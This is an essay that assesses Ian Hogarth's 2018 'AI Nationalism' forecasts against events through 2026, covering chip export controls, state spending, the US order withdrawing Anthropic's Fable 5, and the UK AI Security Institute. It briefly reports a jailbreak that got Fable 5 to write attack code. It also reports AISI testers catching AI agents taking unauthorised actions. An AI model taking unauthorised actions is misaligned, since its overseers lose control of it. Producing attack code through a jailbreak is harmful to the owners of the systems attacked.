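The evidence on the controls is mixed. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds limited progress towards holding back Chinese AI and clear evidence that the controls sped up China's drive for self-reliance. But China had been pursuing self-reliance in chips since at least 2014, so the controls can explain only the acceleration.

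Estimates put the gap between the two countries' models at months rather than years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on a general benchmark index. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that American labs have not released, so the real gap may be larger.

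A short gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. But restricted chips did reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination, so the difference points to servers that travelled through third countries.

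The same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export, so this does not prove smuggling. But the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues argue is far too much for anything but AI servers. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. They sell supply-chain data and keep some of their evidence private, so their total is less certain than the existence of a large leak in the export controls.

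The controls may harm American companies beyond lost sales. *Techno-nationalism's paradox in international standard setting* (Qingqing Chen and Hong Yu Xiao, 2026) found that the sanctions on Huawei reduced the relative influence of American companies in 3GPP, the body that sets technical standards for mobile networks. Chen and Xiao argue that companies shape standards by working with others, so a ban on sharing technology with one participant can isolate the companies that have to obey it. The finding applies best to technologies that need a common standard, and less to AI chips, where Nvidia's influence comes mainly from the quality of its products.

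### The spending forecast

Hogarth cited an estimate that the largest technology multinationals spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, which is the essay's only baseline for a rise of 10 to 100 times. A tenfold rise from there would be $200–300 billion a year, and a hundredfold rise would be $2–3 trillion.

Five large technology companies had combined capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The agency expected that spending to rise by another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion. That is 23 times the upper estimate for 2016 and 35 times the lower one.

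The comparison is rough because capital spending includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but leaves out researchers' salaries and all other companies' spending. Adjusting for inflation since 2016 would reduce the multiple by about a quarter, and starting from 2018, when Hogarth was writing, would reduce it further. Even if only half the $700 billion went on AI, the increase would be 12 to 18 times, so the total is probably within his range.

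He was much less accurate about who would pay. The main public programmes are small next to what the companies spend:

| Programme | Size | Time the five companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | 8 hours |
| Britain's AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion, public and private | 18 hours |
| The EU's planned AI gigafactories | about €30 billion | 18 days |
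| US CHIPS Act of 2022 | about $53 billion over five years | 4 weeks |
| Chinese state funding for older types of chip | over $150 billion over several years | 11 weeks |

The table uses $700 billion a year and exchange rates of about $1.33 to the pound and $1.17 to the euro. It overstates the governments' relative spending, because most of their programmes last for years. The American and Chinese rows include chips for cars and appliances as well as AI. The Chinese figure comes from Legis1, a site that follows Congress. China's big state chip fund dates from 2014, so Hogarth already knew that Beijing was spending on this scale. The EU plans seven gigafactories, which are very large AI computing centres, and expects private investors to share the cost.

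The press calls Britain's £1.1 billion programme the AI sovereignty plan. The total includes private investment, according to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* allocates £750 million to a national supercomputer, including £400 million for chips, of which £150 million is committed to buying new designs from start-ups and British firms. This purchase commitment matches Hogarth's fifth measure, the state as a major customer. The Sovereign AI fund, launched in April 2026, provides his fourth, direct investment. Even if none of the money overlaps, the two programmes total £1.6 billion, about three times the £500 million he thought inadequate in 2018 and under 4% of the £45 billion defence budget he suggested as a comparison.

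Hogarth's forecast was partly right. State spending on AI has risen, as he predicted, but it hasn't caught up with company spending. In 2018 he estimated that governments spent orders of magnitude less than companies, and this is still true of Britain and the EU.

### Can smaller states compete on compute?

Hogarth based his case for smaller states on computing bills in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The five companies in the energy agency's figures now spend an average of about $140 billion (£105 billion) each a year. That is more than double the defence budget he had in mind and roughly 8% of total British government spending.

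A country that wanted a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would need much less than this, because most of these data centres serve paying customers. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with restricted access to chips, but they draw on a huge home market and many engineers, which Britain and Singapore cannot easily copy. *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), by the British fund Sovereign AI, rejects trying to outspend larger economies and proposes to concentrate on areas where Britain could win. Private investors put £6 billion into British AI companies in 2025, twelve times the size of the fund, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK launches 500m Sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026).

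The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can afford enormous data centres, but they needed the US government's permission to import the chips. Since November 2026, Singapore, one of Hogarth's four examples, has needed permission too, for everyone except qualifying American companies. Hogarth treated compute as something any government could buy, so his forecast was wrong about its availability as well as its price.

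### Dependence on America and China

Hogarth's forecast that countries without AI champions would become dependent has held up better, though not in the form he took from Kai-Fu Lee. Lee expected such countries to be unable to tax foreign AI companies and to eventually accept welfare subsidies from America or China in exchange for market access. No country has made that bargain, and Britain has taxed the local revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces since 2020.

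British politicians now worry more about access to critical technology. Members of Parliament warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for it, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. They had some reason to worry, since the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

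More domestic data centres would only partly reduce dependence on foreign AI. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can host its own systems and switch between suppliers, but if the best models belong to companies abroad, it has operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty. The best counterargument is that a British company can download an open-weight model and keep running it whatever a foreign government decides. If such models are only three months behind the best closed ones, the company gives up little. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the chips that run them are mostly American designs, and nobody is obliged to publish the next version. Hogarth was partly right, because the dependence is real but falls well short of colonialism.

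### Priority and pace

Hogarth's largest claim was that AI policy would become the single most important area of government policy. Government budgets do not support this, since the CHIPS Act works out at about $10 billion a year, around 1% of American defence spending. Elections support it slightly more. AI was a prominent issue in the American midterms of November 2026, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that it rarely decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

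The strongest evidence for the claim comes from foreign policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, rather than the Commerce Department's own specialists, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges. AI is now one of the main issues in relations between the US and China. But it does not outrank defence, health or the economy in general, so the forecast had not come true by December 2026.

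Hogarth also expected rivalry between states to speed up AI. AI has advanced quickly, but whether rivalry was the cause is hard to tell from the timing, because the political race and the commercial boom began almost together. The United States introduced its first broad chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Funding is better evidence, and most of the money for AI's growth came from companies competing for customers. The US government's most forceful intervention was intended to slow a rival down.

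Rivalry has probably had more effect in China, where the controls gave the state and its companies a stronger reason to build their own chips. In the United States, its main effect may have been to discourage restraint, because people object to any proposal to slow down by saying that China would not. That effect is hard to measure and could be large. But companies have largely funded American AI and set its pace since 2018, whereas the government did both in the Manhattan Project, which was Hogarth's model.

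## State power over AI labs and Hogarth's taskforce

Hogarth put nationalisation last on his list because governments had used it least. No government appears to have nationalised a leading AI lab since then. But in June 2026 the US government made a lab in which it owned no shares withdraw its best models within hours.

### Ownership

The closest examples of state ownership are in chipmaking. In September 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence paid an American company £20 million for a factory in County Durham that makes semiconductors for military equipment. This was an outright nationalisation, though the factory is unrelated to AI models. In August 2025 the US government took roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel in grants. The government did not get a seat on Intel's board.

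In June 2026 President Trump talked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. No deal seems to have followed by early December. Price is one obstacle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. That is close to a year of American defence spending. Nationalising the company by force would not be much cheaper, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. When Hogarth imagined Britain buying back DeepMind, his highest guess at its value was $50 billion.

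China has gone further by taking small stakes in technology companies. The 1% "special management shares" were mostly still under discussion when Hogarth mentioned them. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, and state funds later took similar shares in Alibaba subsidiaries. The state mainly wanted a say over what these companies show their users, so the shares are only loosely connected to AI research. Hogarth's ninth measure has not happened at AI labs, though there has been some movement towards it in neighbouring industries.

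### The order to Anthropic

Hogarth's fifth measure, the state as a major customer, was supposed to help domestic champions, but it also gives the state a way to punish them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

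On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

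Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and this prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. All of them could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

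Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that its models were only slightly ahead of rivals, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those rivals. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The officials' security argument is a poor explanation for why they singled out Anthropic, though none of this proves that they acted out of spite.

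### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the regulations it uses for chips. It can send an "is informed" letter privately telling a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The export rules are hard to apply to Fable 5 because its users never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. Officials could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's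 ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to finished software, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it.

The department also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, to justify an order against every foreigner.

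Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. The order therefore had a weak legal basis. A legal technology company sued over it on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

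### Allies and foreign staff

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reported that the order also cut off Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and even the British government institute that tests AI models for danger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because so many systems depended on one supplier. The shutdown is better evidence for Hogarth's forecast of dependence than anything before 2026.

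The ban on foreign staff worked against US interests. Rozenshtein warned that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards and would make foreign talent harder to recruit in the longer run. Hogarth had estimated in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and he expected states to compete for them.

The department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its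 most capable models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

The administration took a softer approach to OpenAI. On 25 June it asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time a US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reported that OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The limits ended in early July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed one.

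Officially, all of this is voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The White House told Fortune in August that it had no plans to publish the framework for vetting those models. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their most restricted models. The White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. What happened to Anthropic in June gives labs good reason to treat the government's requests as orders.

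Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects that restricting a model just before its release doesn't slow the research behind it and won't fully prevent the technology from spreading. That seems right, especially when rivals abroad are only months behind.

Hogarth was partly right about state power over AI labs. He argued that governments would become primary actors in AI, and by 2026 the US government was deciding who could use the best models. But he expected states to protect their national champions from foreigners, whereas in June 2026 the US government took an American champion's newest products off the market both at home and abroad.

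### Research that stays secret

Hogarth thought the most likely outcome was that labs would stop publishing some key research to avoid helping malicious actors. For years, labs that withheld research did so partly to protect themselves from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data or computing power, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months so that rivals could not use them.

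A much clearer example came in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and had told the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and helps protect its systems, then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. This account comes from The New York Times, as relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

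On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Anthropic is keeping only some of its cryptography research secret, since it had published four other papers five days earlier, one of which described a new attack.

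The forecast was right, and the companies gave a reason close to the one Hogarth predicted. He deserves only modest credit, though, because OpenAI had announced in 2018 that it expected to publish less. He was less specific about the state's role. He wrote that labs or countries might "go dark", but the NSA reportedly asked private labs to do so.

He also expected secrecy to favour the largest companies and states. Several Chinese labs have so far made that less true by releasing open-weight models. In 2025, DeepSeek also published a detailed account of how it trained its R1 model. Releasing weights falls short of open research, because people can run and modify the model without seeing the data behind it, but it limits what American secrecy can achieve. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*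 (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

### Hogarth changes his emphasis

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hogarth published the essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent machine that learns and acts without supervision and could transform the world beyond anyone's control. He estimated that fewer than 100 people at the leading labs were working on aligning such systems with human intentions. He suggested that governments ban the most dangerous research outside a single, highly secure facility. He also admitted that he had helped fund the race by investing in companies including Anthropic.

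In "AI Nationalism" in 2018, Hogarth feared that Britain would lose the AI race. By the time he wrote in the Financial Times, he feared that somebody would win it before anyone knew how to make the result safe. The two essays are compatible, since the first had already called the race dangerous, but they call for different policies, because government funding that helps a country's companies catch up also speeds up the race.

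Later that month the British government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt next generation of safe AI* (2023), the taskforce's first brief included building "sovereign" capabilities, and the government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for AI models and on buying AI for public services. This is very close to what Hogarth proposed in his 2018 essay. He became chair in June, and the work soon turned to safety.

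| From | Name | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Sovereign capability, AI in public services, safety |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Assessing the dangers of the most advanced models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Testing models before and after release |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | The same testing, with more emphasis on crime and national security |

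The most important change came in November 2023, when the government set up the AI Safety Institute and gave it the Taskforce's safety research and model testing. The technology ministry kept the other two parts of the original mission, strengthening British AI capabilities and finding uses for AI in the public sector, so Hogarth's organisation was no longer formally responsible for the policy he was known for.

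His investments were a conflict of interest. He sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from his stake in a fourth, Stability AI. The sales used June 2023 prices, so he gained nothing from events after his appointment, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural and agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions on companies within the institute's scope.

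Hogarth was probably still chair in mid-2026, but his position in December is uncertain. The department's register lists a term that ended on 9 December 2025, but officials last updated it in February 2025, so it wouldn't show a later extension. The AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in mid-2026, which suggests that the government extended his term. In September the government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name the chair.

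### Bletchley and the limits of goodwill

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should address this risk together. Leading AI companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, though China did not join that agreement.

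Ten other countries have since set up organisations like AISI, often with British help (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This is the most successful cooperation to come out of Hogarth's work, but it is far from the global non-profit he hoped for in 2018. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the follow-up summit in Paris. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reported that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to work through it with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

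AISI has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, about what the five big technology companies spend in an hour. Its results have still been hard for the labs to ignore. In April 2026 it found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab.

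But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, though it gave comparable American organisations access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

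Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, still called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

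AISI's methods differed from those proposed in the 2018 essay. Hogarth wanted Britain to invest in its own AI companies and protect them, but he went on to run an organisation that tests other countries' models. The investment came later from another part of government, through the Sovereign AI fund.

AISI's aim is closer to that of the original essay. Hogarth wanted Britain to have a credible seat in international negotiations over AI, and AISI won one quickly and cheaply, without a national champion company. Britain probably couldn't have built a frontier lab for £66 million a year, so testing was a sensible use of the money. But Hogarth had also argued that a country's influence would depend on having its own companies. In September 2026 the White House interrupted AISI's work by asking two American companies for a favour, which bore out his argument.
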